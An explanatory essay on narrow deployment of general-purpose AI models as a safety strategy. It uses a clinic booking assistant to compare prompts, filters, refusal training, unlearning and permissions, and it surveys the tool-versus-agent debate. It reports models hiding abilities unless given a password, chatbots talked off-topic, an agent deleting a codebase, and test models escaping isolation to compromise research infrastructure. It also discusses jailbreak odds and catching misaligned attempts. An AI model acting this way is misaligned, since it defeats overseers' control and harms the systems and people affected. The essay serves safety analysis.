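# Narrow deployment of general-purpose AI models as a safety strategy

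## What does it mean to deploy a general-purpose model narrowly?

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of tasks because its developer trained it on broad data. Familiar examples are the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Narrow deployment means using such a model in one limited role. Businesses routinely do this when they pay for access to a developer's model, build it into their own software and offer it to the public as a shopping assistant or support line. Narrow deployment might also serve as a safety strategy. If a model that could contribute to a catastrophe is used only for one small job, the catastrophe may become less likely.

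A medical clinic might put an assistant on its website to book appointments. A patient types what she needs, and the assistant looks up free slots and writes the booking into the calendar. The assistant's scope, meaning the requests and actions the clinic intends to allow, is limited to making, moving and canceling appointments, and perhaps giving directions to the building. Requests for help with a spreadsheet formula or with growing a virus in the laboratory are both out of scope because they are unrelated to booking, even though only the virus request could do harm.

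The underlying model can probably handle both. On software, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a move from models that complete a few lines of code to models that work alone on complex tasks for hours or even days. On virology, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 13 models on a test of laboratory methods and troubleshooting with human pathogens. The models scored between 48.3% and 61%, against 31% for human experts. A clinic that chose a free model to save money would face the same issue. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models that anyone can download, reports a test of 350 virology troubleshooting questions on which every model in the comparison beat the average human score of 40%. Tests like these measure knowledge, which is not the same as the ability to carry out an attack, but it is still knowledge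 that a booking form doesn't need.

### The parts of the assistant

A model's capabilities are stored in its weights, the learned numbers that set how strongly the units of its network connect to one another. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the outputs improve. A clinic that rents a model never sees the weights. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, which changes the weights somewhat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a general-purpose model that learns from a large collection of radiological images.

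The system prompt, by contrast, is a set of standing written instructions that a deployer gives the model before any user arrives, and the model reads it afresh with each conversation. According to the legal and security publication Lawfare, these prompts generally specify a tone and the model's intended and unintended purposes. The clinic's prompt might be a page long and cover who the clinic is, its opening hours, and what to do if a patient mentions chest pain.

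A language model by itself only produces text. To make a booking, other software has to read that text, recognise a request to the calendar and carry it out. This arrangement is called tool access, and the deployer decides which tools to connect. Teaching material from VIPS, an engineering college, lists what a scheduling assistant typically needs: a feed of free slots, the doctors' calendars matched to their specialties, and records of which patients have agreed to be contacted. Once a model has tools and can take several steps toward a goal, people call it an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reserves the word for AI that makes plans, adapts over multiple steps and acts on its environment "with little to no human oversight". The clinic assistant is a modest agent by that standard, since it checks the calendar, asks the patient a question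 and makes the booking without anyone watching.

The assistant and the model are therefore different things. Bengio and colleagues distinguish an AI model from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components such as filters and a chat window. Under this distinction, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. The clinic likewise runs a narrow system built around a general model. Most confusion about narrow deployment seems to come from assuming that the model is narrow because the system is.

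### Four places for a limit

*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts protective measures by what they act on. Narrowed to a single deployment and with plain instructions added, its scheme leaves four places where the clinic or its supplier can set limits: instructions and filters, training that teaches the model to refuse, removal of abilities from the weights, and permissions outside the model.

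The simplest way to limit a model is to add a sentence to its system prompt. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how the developer Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, lets a deployer stop the model from producing anything unrelated to its "core use case". The model should treat such restrictions as a new employee would treat a manager's instructions. An airline can write "Do not discuss current weather conditions even if asked to" without explaining why. If the prompt neither covers nor excludes a request, the model should generally help, so a bot that supports one software product can typically answer a general coding question too. Similarly, a clinic that writes only "You are our booking assistant" hasn't prohibited the model from helping with other requests.

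Company chatbots can answer questions well outside the purpose they were deployed for. In The Information's *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild*, Kevin McLaughlin and Aaron Holmes report that the startup Sierra apologised to the clothing retailer Gap after someone talked Gap's chatbot into answering questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany. The chatbot of Glean, a search company, recommended two to three bottles when simply asked how much vodka to buy for a party of about 20. Researchers can measure how often models keep to an explicit list of permitted topics.

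A filter is a separate program that reads messages on their way into or out of the model and stops or diverts some of them. The clinic could use one to discard any message that is not about appointments before the model receives it. According to the news site VKTR, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has a filter that passes sensitive requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Prompts and filters change which requests the clinic assistant answers without changing the model's weights.

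**Training that teaches refusal.** Developers can fine-tune a model on requests paired with refusals, or have people rate its answers and train it toward the ones they prefer. If its supplier offers fine-tuning, the clinic could train its assistant on transcripts that show it refusing everything except bookings. The assistant would then decline the virus question even with an empty system prompt. This training changes the weights, but it mostly affects the tendency to answer, so the virology knowledge would remain in the model. The Frontier Model Forum writes that current safety training modifies surface behaviour "without altering underlying model capabilities", and that further training on harmful examples, sometimes only dozens, can undo it.

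**Removal of abilities from the weights.** A developer can leave virology papers out of the training data, or try to remove the knowledge later by unlearning (training meant to erase a chosen ability) or pruning (deleting parts of the network that the task does not need). It can also use distillation, which trains a new and usually smaller model to imitate the outputs of another. The Frontier Model Forum gives the hypothetical example of a distilled model that excels at medical diagnosis but lacks the knowledge needed for biological weapons. Where removal succeeds, the clinic assistant lacks the virology knowledge, so a user cannot extract it by rewording the question. However, the model keeps any ability that nobody thought to remove, and a user may be able to supply the missing knowledge by pasting it into the conversation.

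**Permissions outside the model.** The clinic leaves the model unchanged and restricts the actions its outputs can trigger. The Frontier Model Forum lists limited network access, restricted file permissions, human approval before any code runs, and time limits on autonomous operation. Under the security rule of least privilege, each part of a system gets only the access its task needs, so the assistant could see free slots and book them but could not access the billing system. Ordinary software around the model enforces this limit, so enforcement does not depend on the model's behavior.

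However, it doesn't remove any of the model's abilities or restrict the conversation. An assistant whose only tool is a calendar can still explain in chat how to grow a virus. Even a small permission can expose sensitive information. VIPS points out that appointment history can reveal a patient's condition, because a visit to an oncology or mental health clinic is informative by itself.

Limits on what a model is told to do, what it can access and what it is capable of doing therefore need separate evidence. We learn little about whether a model could get past the calendar software from a test in which it ignores its system prompt. A model that no longer has knowledge of virology may still program competently and have far too much access to the clinic's network.

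### Abilities out of sight

A latent capability is an ability that a model has but does not show in its present role. The clinic assistant's knowledge of virology is normally latent. The clinic could read a year of transcripts, find only bookings, and still not know whether the assistant has that knowledge.

Asking the model directly may not settle it either. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and Roger (2024) fine-tuned language models to hide some of their abilities. The models performed at full strength only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise imitated a much weaker model. Simple prompting often fails to bring out all that a model can do, but fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover the locked abilities in full without the password. The experiment shows that a model can perform poorly in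 one setting at something it is able to do well, and that a small amount of training can bring the ability out. It does not show that commercial models hide anything, since Greenblatt and Roger built the lock themselves. They add that fine-tuning may be unreliable where good demonstrations do not exist, for instance when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people writing them.

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to do many different tasks well, "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market" (quoted in Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). Putting the model behind a booking form therefore does not change its legal class. Light adaptation also does not make the clinic responsible for it as a model provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a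 company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original training. A clinic that fine-tunes on booking transcripts will use far less.

### Narrow models and restricted users

A narrow model lacks abilities outside its domain, so it doesn't need instructions not to use them. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is the standard example. As Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* recounts, its developers trained it on amino acid sequences and on protein structures that laboratories had already determined, and it predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. AlphaFold can't write a holiday itinerary under any system prompt, whereas the clinic assistant can but has instructions not to.

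The line between narrow and general-purpose models is less clear than this contrast suggests. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins interact with DNA, RNA and potential drugs, and Bengio and colleagues count it as general-purpose because scientists can adapt it to a variety of tasks. That is a reasonable use of the term, but those tasks are all in molecular biology. For safety, it seems better to ask which abilities a model lacks than whether it is narrow, because a narrow model can still be dangerous if its one domain is dangerous.

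Limiting a model's tasks is also different from limiting who may use it, though recent announcements make the two easy to confuse. Anthropic and OpenAI have each restricted access to a model to selected users, who then face fewer restrictions on what they can do with it. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, describing it as "the same underlying model as Fable 5" with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives people more powerful capabilities as they pass higher levels of verification. The top tier gets GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on work such as hunting for software vulnerabilities.

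The clinic could limit who uses the assistant, what the assistant does, or both. Narrow deployment here means limiting what it does. If the clinic only requires patients to log in, a registered patient may still get an answer about viruses. If it restricts the assistant to bookings and leaves the page open to everyone, a stranger can use it, but only to book.

### The question

Suppose a general-purpose model has abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe. The Frontier Model Forum names three such domains: help with weapons of mass destruction, sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems that improve themselves or conduct AI research on their own. The harm might come through misuse, when people deliberately cause it with the model's help, or through misalignment, when the model pursues ends that its developers and users did not intend. If the model keeps these abilities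 but is deployed in one role with one kind of limit, how much lower is the chance of catastrophic harm than in the same role without that limit?

Instructions, filters, refusal training and permissions satisfy the "given" by construction. Removal may not, so the first step is to check whether the abilities are really gone. The comparison also covers only one deployment at a time. The clinic's limits don't affect copies of the same model running elsewhere under other people's instructions, so the risk from the clinic's assistant could fall almost to zero while the overall risk from the model stayed the same.

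## Why might a narrow tool be safer than a general agent?

The case for limited AI systems is older than today's language models, and the people who made it mostly had in mind systems that take no actions or can do only one kind of thing. The clinic's assistant fits neither description, because it writes to a calendar and the model inside it can do far more than book appointments. Whether each of the classic arguments applies to it depends on what that argument assumes.

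### Showing a plan and carrying it out

Tool AI gives people answers or plans and leaves them to decide and act. The LessWrong forum's entry *Tool AI* credits the term to Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In May 2012 he criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group that expected advanced AI to be an agent and worked on giving it safe goals. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the relevant part of his critique.

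His example is Google Maps. The program scores several routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The program isn't rewarded when the driver follows its route, so it has no incentive to trick him.

Karnofsky boiled the contrast down to two sets of instructions that share their opening step: given a fixed body of data D, calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P. An agent then executes A. A tool displays A, along with its likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that score well. Karnofsky also wrote this out as a short program, and in slightly tidier notation both systems compute

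A* = the action A that maximises U(f(A, D))

where f predicts the outcome of an action from the data and U scores that outcome by what the user asked for. The agent's last line is execute(A*) and the tool's is report(A*).

The argument depends on the calculation being a separate step, so that programmers can choose what follows it. Karnofsky thought that nearly all software meets this condition. IBM's Watson answered questions aloud on the quiz show Jeopardy!, but it could have listed its top candidate answers with a score for each. He also thought, without high confidence, that intelligence in general works by considering and scoring actions before taking any. If so, even a very capable AI could run as a tool. Neither of the tool's two steps involves acting to maximise anything in the world, so he saw no reason to expect deception.

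People had already raised several objections to Karnofsky. Some argued that powerful AI would come from a program rewriting its own code, which would make it an agent. He answered that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement, stop, and yield a better tool. Others argued that a tool needs data, and that collecting data is an action. He replied that a tool, as he defined it, works with the data it is given and can suggest how to collect more if that would help. The last objection was that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals, a theme Gwern later took up in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Karnofsky replied that anyone reckless enough to do so would also ignore a theory of safe goals, so the remedy was security against such people.

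Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute answered a month later in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He disputed the claim about ordinary software, arguing that most code acts without human approval because getting it would take too much effort or add too little. For example, a computer reallocates memory, a car adjusts its fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Programs that make suggestions seem typical because they are the ones people notice.

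### Checking the explanation

Yudkowsky's main objection concerns the harmless-looking line report(A*). When the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, a full answer to "why?" is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. If a system proposes a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, its users cannot verify for themselves that the protein will fold as promised. (AlphaFold has since made that particular check easier, but then another AI system is doing the checking.)

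A designer might require that the user understand the program's plan, but the program would then optimise the user's state of mind as well. Yudkowsky borrows an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system predicts that the patient will take his own life if told that he will certainly die soon, so it tells him that. His death makes the statement true and eliminates the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky argued that nobody had turned the English phrase "just make suggestions" into a specification that could be shown to be safe. He did not claim that any particular failure of this kind was certain.

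Stuart Armstrong had reached a similar conclusion in *Tools versus agents* (2012), where he assumed a superintelligent system with no objectives except those people give it. A harmful plan from such a system would read more like "implement this algorithm, fund that research lab, send this email", with no label saying it was harmful, and people would judge it by the system's own summary. They also couldn't compare samples to pick the best way of summarising, because they wouldn't know what the samples summarised.

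Armstrong found one real difference between tools and agents. An agent could carry out a plan to kill people one after another, whereas people following such a plan from a tool would stop after a victim or two. But a plan that people abandon halfway doesn't achieve its goal, so a tool that ranks plans by their results will rank highly those that nobody wants to stop until it is too late. He judged the tool "slightly safer than a free agent AI, but not by much".

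*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) explains that an AI adviser's incentive to mislead its clients depends largely on what it optimises. Suppose a client follows advice a with probability p(a), which leads to an outcome worth V(a), and otherwise things stay as they are, at a value of zero. An adviser that optimises for results maximises p(a) × V(a). It would prefer a plan worth 6 that 90% of clients accept (5.4) to a plan worth 10 that 20% accept (2). It would also gain by misdescribing the better plan until more clients accepted it. An adviser that optimises for results on condition that the client accepts maximises V(a) alone, so it offers the plan worth 10 and gains nothing from persuasion.

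In theory, this seems to answer Armstrong's point about seductive plans. It doesn't ensure that V measures what the client cares about, which Drexler says depends on the quality of the options and of their assessment. He also expects competition to work against this approach, because developers who measure success by demand will end up with appealing advice. Developers commonly train chat models toward answers that people rate highly, which makes the models more like the adviser that profits from persuasion. The 2026 Singapore Consensus research agenda notes that such training can teach a chatbot to pander to its users' opinions.

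Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is wary of assuming that less agency means more safety. Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 15* (2014) summarizes his four categories of system. An oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a command and waits for the next, a sovereign acts on its own toward objectives that may be long-range, and a tool is not designed to pursue goals at all. Bostrom worries that a tool running a powerful enough search for solutions may behave much as if it had a goal. He thinks a system with an explicitly agent-like structure can be easier to predict, because its designers have at least written down its goals.

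Two of his points about oracles carry over to present-day models. First, any of these types could ultimately do more or less what the others can. If an oracle can explain how to build an agent, a willing user can build one. Second, people can misuse an oracle that works exactly as intended, so preventing the AI from acting does little to stop a person from acting on its answers.

Grace also doubts how well human approval would work, because an AI that has misunderstood what people value may not know which details of its plan to point out to them. Previewing the plan helps most when the AI is aware that something might be unwelcome, and hardly helps when it is wrong about what people would accept.

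### Many services instead of one agent

Karnofsky and his critics argued about how a single very capable system would behave. Drexler questions whether such a system is needed. In his account, general competence comes from a large collection of AI services, such as translation, image recognition and engineering design. One of these services develops new ones. The collection could do almost anything, including improve itself, without any one part having broad aims.

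Drexler describes an engineering design system made of separate components. One talks with the client about what to build, another turns the conversation into technical specifications, and the core of the system generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them. People choose among the results. Each component has a task that ends, and Drexler argues that systems optimised for bounded tasks need not have the open-ended goals that would make self-preservation or gathering resources useful to them.

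Drexler's most important point for narrow deployment is that a system can have very broad knowledge and still do only a narrow task. Some narrow jobs need a great deal of knowledge, so keeping a system ignorant is not always a practical way to make it safe. A good translator, for example, has to understand sport, chemistry, cultural references and human motives. Google's translation system of the time handled 12 language pairs in both directions with a single network, and trained on large collections of general text. Yet it only took in a string of text and returned another, and training had shaped it for nothing else. According to Drexler, optimising a system for both quality and efficiency would focus all its computation on the translation.

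Drexler warns that the services model is not inherently safe, because AI services could help people build dangerous agents and could strengthen bad actors. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of the report adds that he expects someone to build a self-improving general agent eventually. He hopes that by then there will be enough capable services, such as systems that detect anomalies and plan strategy, to help people contain it.

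A different objection has probably held up better. Knowledge from one domain helps in others, so one broadly trained system may be cheaper and better than a hundred narrow ones. Drexler recognized part of this, noting that a module for translating chemistry textbooks would benefit from models trained on mathematics. Developers have gone much further, and now sell the same model for translation, programming and answering the phone at a clinic. The market did produce many bounded services, but a large share of them use a general model.

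### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, starts from general-purpose models and asks which combination of properties makes a system dangerous. He names autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). When he wrote, in March 2025, only humans had all three to a high degree. He thinks this combination makes people so effective, and that a machine with all three at or above the level of top experts could replace people wholesale and escape their control.

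In the essay's ninth chapter, *Engineering the future*, Aguirre gives examples of systems that are strong in only one of autonomy, generality and capability. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. A small language model is general but has little autonomy or capability. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, is extremely capable but only at that game. Systems that combine two of the properties are more useful and riskier, and he writes that they will take major efforts to manage. For now, he would not build full AGI or superintelligence, which combine all three.

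A narrow tool can still be dangerous. Aguirre contrasts a chainsaw with a pet tiger. The chainsaw can cut off your leg, but unlike the tiger, it has no inclinations of its own. He worries that powerful tools could replace the team of chemists that a would-be poisoner now has to find, pay and persuade. Asked whether people can manage such tools, he answers "a clear…maybe", and only while the tools stay about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025.

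He also says that people should be central to what the system does, and that where it acts alone, a guarantee should limit its scope of action. He means a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe the number, as engineers give in other safety-critical fields. He hopes mathematical proofs about software will eventually provide this for AI, but says they currently work only for quite short programs and simple properties.

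The Singapore Consensus, which more than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped to write, takes over Aguirre's diagram and adds its own examples. AlphaFold is highly intelligent in one domain, with little autonomy or generality, and a robotic lawn mower is autonomous but neither general nor intelligent. A future self-driving car that outperforms every human driver would combine autonomy with intelligence, yet it would pose a negligible risk of loss of control because all it can do is drive. The Consensus then proposes research on limiting each property:

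- To limit autonomy, developers can confine an agent to a sandbox, an environment that restricts how it can affect anything outside. The Consensus gives the example of an agent that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025.
- To limit generality, they can use unlearning to suppress abilities in high-risk domains, at the cost of some legitimate uses. Making the suppression robust remains a persistent problem.
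- To limit intelligence, they can match the model to the job, since people often ask for simple facts or summaries that don't need the most capable model available.

These methods control what the system can access, what its weights contain, or which model the deployer picks. None of them consists of telling a capable model to stay on topic. The Consensus also cautions that methods for avoiding hazardous capabilities are not always reliable or competitive in practice.

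The scheme is a sensible way to sort systems, but it is fairly weak evidence because nobody has measured how risk rises as the properties combine. It applies much better to loss of control than to misuse, since a system that could only design pathogens would score low on generality despite being dangerous.

Other proposals try to keep intelligence while giving up one of the remaining properties. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued for specialised systems in the New York Times in 2025, which amounts to giving up generality. Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI" would instead give up agency, explaining and predicting without pursuing goals of its own. The Singapore Consensus considers using it as a guardrail around an agent. The guardrail would estimate the probability that a proposed action violates any plausible reading of the safety rules, and block the action if that probability were too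 high. This might be an attractive addition to a narrow deployment, because the deployer would not need to make the agent itself trustworthy. But it is still a proposal, and the guardrail would need a good enough model of the world to predict the consequences of the agent's actions.

### When only the job is narrow

The self-driving car is safe from one kind of catastrophe because it can only drive. The same argument applies to the clinic's assistant only if someone removes its other abilities from the model's weights. Aguirre allows for systems made of many parts, provided no single part comes close to AGI. A simple booking system built around a frontier model meets that condition less well as frontier models improve.

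The clinic can still apply Karnofsky's separable step between the model and the calendar software, where it can always replace "execute" with "report". The model's internal process has no such separable step. Karnofsky pictured a program that scores each option on a known parameter and can show its working. A language model's answer comes out of its weights, and Aguirre notes that nobody can read those the way they could read such a program's scores. The clinic can thus control whether the output leads to an action, but it can't inspect a list of scores to find out why the model proposed that action.

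Narrow deployment, such as a prompt about appointments, also doesn't erase any unwanted goals a model picked up in training. Language models behaved much like tools for some years, which Aguirre attributes largely to their weakness. To complete a 20-step task even half the time, a model must succeed at each step about 97% of the time. Early models were not that reliable, but safety that depends on this weakness disappears as models improve.

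Drexler's argument looks the most promising because he explicitly allows a system with a narrow task to have broad knowledge. Booking an appointment is a bounded task that ends within minutes and requires no long-term planning. However, Drexler's translator was narrow because it was trained only to translate, whereas the clinic's model was trained on many kinds of tasks and the system prompt only selects one of them. The clinic's assistant can therefore produce a poem or a laboratory protocol as well as a booking confirmation, while the translator could only produce translations. Drexler's argument still supports the claim that little can go wrong on a catastrophic scale if the assistant does only its job, but it gives no reason to assume that the assistant will do only that.

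Narrow deployment avoids some of the objections to tool AI. Yudkowsky and Armstrong worried that a superintelligent adviser would produce plans too complicated for people to check. A general model confined to booking clinic appointments is safer in this respect, because its legitimate outputs are small and easy to verify. A receptionist can see at a glance whether a booking for Tuesday at ten is right, and the clinic could automatically reject anything that isn't a valid appointment.

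The clinic can also choose a less capable model, as the Singapore Consensus suggests. This lowers the risk from long, autonomous work more reliably than the risk from dangerous knowledge. OpenAI's freely downloadable models did well on virology too, so a model less capable than the frontier is not necessarily harmless.

The clinic's assistant is narrow, but it isn't a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because it books appointments without asking anyone. A research assistant that answers questions on every subject and never acts would be a tool without being narrow. The clinic's assistant would be both narrow and a tool if it only proposed bookings and a receptionist confirmed them. That would restore the human decision Karnofsky's argument relies on, but also bring back much of the work the clinic bought the assistant to avoid.

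## Which catastrophic risks can a narrow role reduce?

A narrow role can prevent a catastrophe only if some step toward the catastrophe involves the model acting in that role. If someone asks a clinic's assistant how to grow a virus, a good limit on what the assistant will answer can keep him from getting instructions from it. That limit can't stop someone from copying the model's weights from the supplier's servers, because he can do that without using the assistant.

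*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) lists mistakes and structural risks alongside misuse and misalignment. Mistakes involve no adversary, and structural risks emerge from interactions among many people and systems, with no single one at fault. It also helps to consider theft of the weights and the developer's own use of the model separately, because both bypass the narrow deployment.

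### Misuse by users

A person who misuses a model wants to cause harm, gets help from the model, and then acts on it. The clinic's limits prevent the person from getting that help. Shah and colleagues list restricting a model to vetted users and use cases as one of their defences, because it leaves an attacker fewer dangerous capabilities to target.

A limit on scope is easier to enforce than a ban on harmful content when an attacker splits a weapons project into questions that each look like chemistry homework. A harm filter has to detect the pattern across those questions, whereas the filter on a clinic's appointment assistant only has to detect that chemistry is unrelated to appointments. This advantage disappears if the assistant's job is itself dangerous, as it would be in a virology laboratory.

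How much the limit lowers the overall risk depends on what else the attacker could do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could estimate this. The developer works out how long a novice would need to cause the harm without the AI and with the safeguarded AI, then compares both times with how long such people are willing to spend. The clinic's limit achieves little if the attacker can ask a poorly guarded chatbot instead. It matters more if the other chatbots are well guarded, because attackers will then look for the weakest deployment of the same model. That could easily be a clinic, which is unlikely to have the identity checks and account bans that the hypothetical developer uses.

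### When people supply the goals

Much of the worry about AI catastrophe concerns systems that make their own plans and understand what they could gain from power. One objection is that a catastrophe requires neither. People can supply the goals, decide when to act and hide the operation, while the AI contributes only its skill. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no goals of its own. An intelligence agency could direct a far more capable system in the same way, letting it break into foreign networks while making the strategic decisions itself. Such a catastrophe might also come sooner, because the AI would need fewer abilities.

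This is a good objection to relying on tool AI, but it is weaker against narrow deployment, because a narrow role limits what people can get the AI to do, whether or not the AI has goals. As long as the limit holds, a stranger with a detailed plan for an attack can't get the clinic's assistant to carry out any part of it.

But that reply only covers users, who have to accept the model's scope. Narrow deployment offers some protection against them and almost none against whoever controls the deployment. The clinic can rewrite its system prompt, the developer can remove every restriction, and the intelligence agency would never have imposed any.

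### One success in 50,000 attempts

Even a strong limit can fail if enough people try to get past it. Suppose that one attempt in 10,000 succeeds (an illustration, not a measured rate) and that attempts are independent. If p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n, so

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 50,000 attempts has a 0.0001 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999^50,000, or about 99.3%. On average, five attempts would succeed. A limit that made each attempt 100 times less likely to succeed would lower the chance of any success to about 5%.

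Testing can easily miss a weakness of this size, because a trial of 1,000 attempts would have less than a 10% chance of producing even one success. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, whereas deployed models process billions a day. They estimated how likely each test query was to draw out a harmful answer, including queries that had produced only refusals, and extrapolated from the riskiest ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk from any query among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

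Whether one success matters depends on what it achieves. If five people get the clinic's assistant to write a poem, the clinic loses a few cents. Five answers about viruses are more worrying, but a novice can rarely build a weapon from a single answer. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues count something as a misuse attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it, and they measure how many harmful requests a red team (people paid to defeat the safeguards) can get answered in a given time. One success is enough to matter when the harm needs no further steps and nobody can undo it. For example, if a model copies its own weights to an outside server, the developer can't recall the copy.

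The assumption of independence fails in several ways. Some attempts are much more effective than others. Jones and colleagues give each query its own probability, so the risk is 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), and find that much of the risk often comes from the few most effective queries. Attackers also learn from one another. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak, a simple recipe for getting a model to answer almost any question it would otherwise refuse, can post it online, and p then jumps from one in 10,000 to nearly one.

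Developers learn too, which can push the risk down. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, state the same formula and call it inappropriate for this reason. They consider an AI system that attempts a catastrophe on its own, and a developer that shuts down all its systems as soon as it catches one clear attempt. If attempts are otherwise independent, the chance that one succeeds before the developer catches any is

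P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)]

If the success rate stays at one in 10,000 and the developer catches one attempt in 100, shutting the system down after the first catch, the chance of catastrophe is about 1%, however many attempts the system would otherwise have made. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues caution that a system whose failed attempts go unnoticed may learn how the controls work and do better next time. The shutdown policy also works better against misaligned systems than against misuse, because people constantly try to misuse popular models and no developer would shut everything down each time.

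A narrow role probably makes attempts easier to catch. Almost all of the clinic's traffic concerns appointments, so a message about network passwords stands out more than it would on a general chatbot.

### Mistakes in the job itself

A role can be limited to a narrow subject and still have enormous stakes. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid. Lacking the information that a transmission line needs maintenance, the agent overloads the line and causes an outage. Limiting it to grid management would not have prevented this, because every step was within that role.

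The choice of role can limit the harm from an AI's mistakes. The clinic's assistant might book a patient with chest pain for next month, which could kill him, but it has no way to kill thousands of people at once. Shah and colleagues recommend keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, introducing it in stages, and using "shields" that verify an action is safe before the system takes it. An automatic check for valid appointments would be a simple shield. Shah and colleagues expect severe harm from AI mistakes to be significantly less likely than from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. That seems reasonable for a clinic, but for a power grid it depends on whether operators apply that engineering.

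### Harmful action by a misaligned model

To cause a catastrophe, a misaligned model needs a harmful aim, an opportunity and some means of acting. Whether a narrow task weakens the reasons for such an aim is a separate theoretical question. If the model already has one from its training, telling it "You are our booking assistant" removes none of the three, because we are assuming it is willing to disregard what people intended.

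Permissions can block harmful actions that a model attempts. Shah and colleagues suggest treating the AI as an untrusted insider, much as a bank limits what each employee can do in case one is a thief. A misaligned booking assistant that can only reach a calendar could still cancel appointments or lie to patients, but it couldn't order materials from a laboratory or rent computers to run copies of itself.

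The ability that makes this protection necessary may also weaken it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company's Astra model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Because this ability depends on tools and access, it is a reason to keep permissions strict. But the assistant has access to the calendar software all day, and that software may itself have flaws.

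### Theft and the developer's own use

A narrow role does nothing to prevent the theft of a model's weights. The stolen model runs without the clinic's prompt, filters and permissions, and the thief can fine-tune away any refusal training. Only removing abilities from the model would make it less dangerous once stolen, and only if the thief could not easily restore them. Preventing the theft is mostly up to the developer. Shah and colleagues propose, among other measures, reducing the number of people who can access the weights on their own.

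The developer's own use also bypasses the clinic's limits. At OpenAI, employees can use a new model with access to the internet and company systems before the public can, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The company first tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions, but such tests can miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. The company then paused access and wrote new tests.

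A more serious case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks and had deliberately reduced their safeguards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, which nobody had told them to target. Limiting customers to narrow uses of the models would not have prevented this, because it happened during OpenAI's own testing.

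Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues count internal use as deployment for this reason. A developer could give its internal systems narrow roles too, but this is hard when a model is meant to help with every kind of research, and impossible when the developer is testing everything the model can do. Laws on internal use may matter more here than customers' decisions.

### One flaw in thousands of deployments

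Suppose 5,000 clinics run booking assistants, each with a one in 10,000 chance of failing badly on a given day. If the failures are independent, there is practically no chance that all 5,000 assistants fail on the same day. If the failures all come from one flaw in a shared model, the assistants have a one in 10,000 chance each day of all failing at once. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but only the second case can overwhelm a health system.

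Researchers call this dependence on one system algorithmic monoculture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising the concern that institutions using the same model share its errors and so lose the benefit of having many separate decision-makers. Giving the model a different job in each institution doesn't remove this dependence, because the weights are the same, and a trick that works when the prompt concerns bookings may also work when it concerns billing.

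Buying from several suppliers may help less than expected. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many different attacks it takes to break most of the models in a group. It took fewer after the models had been trained on the outputs of a common parent model than before.

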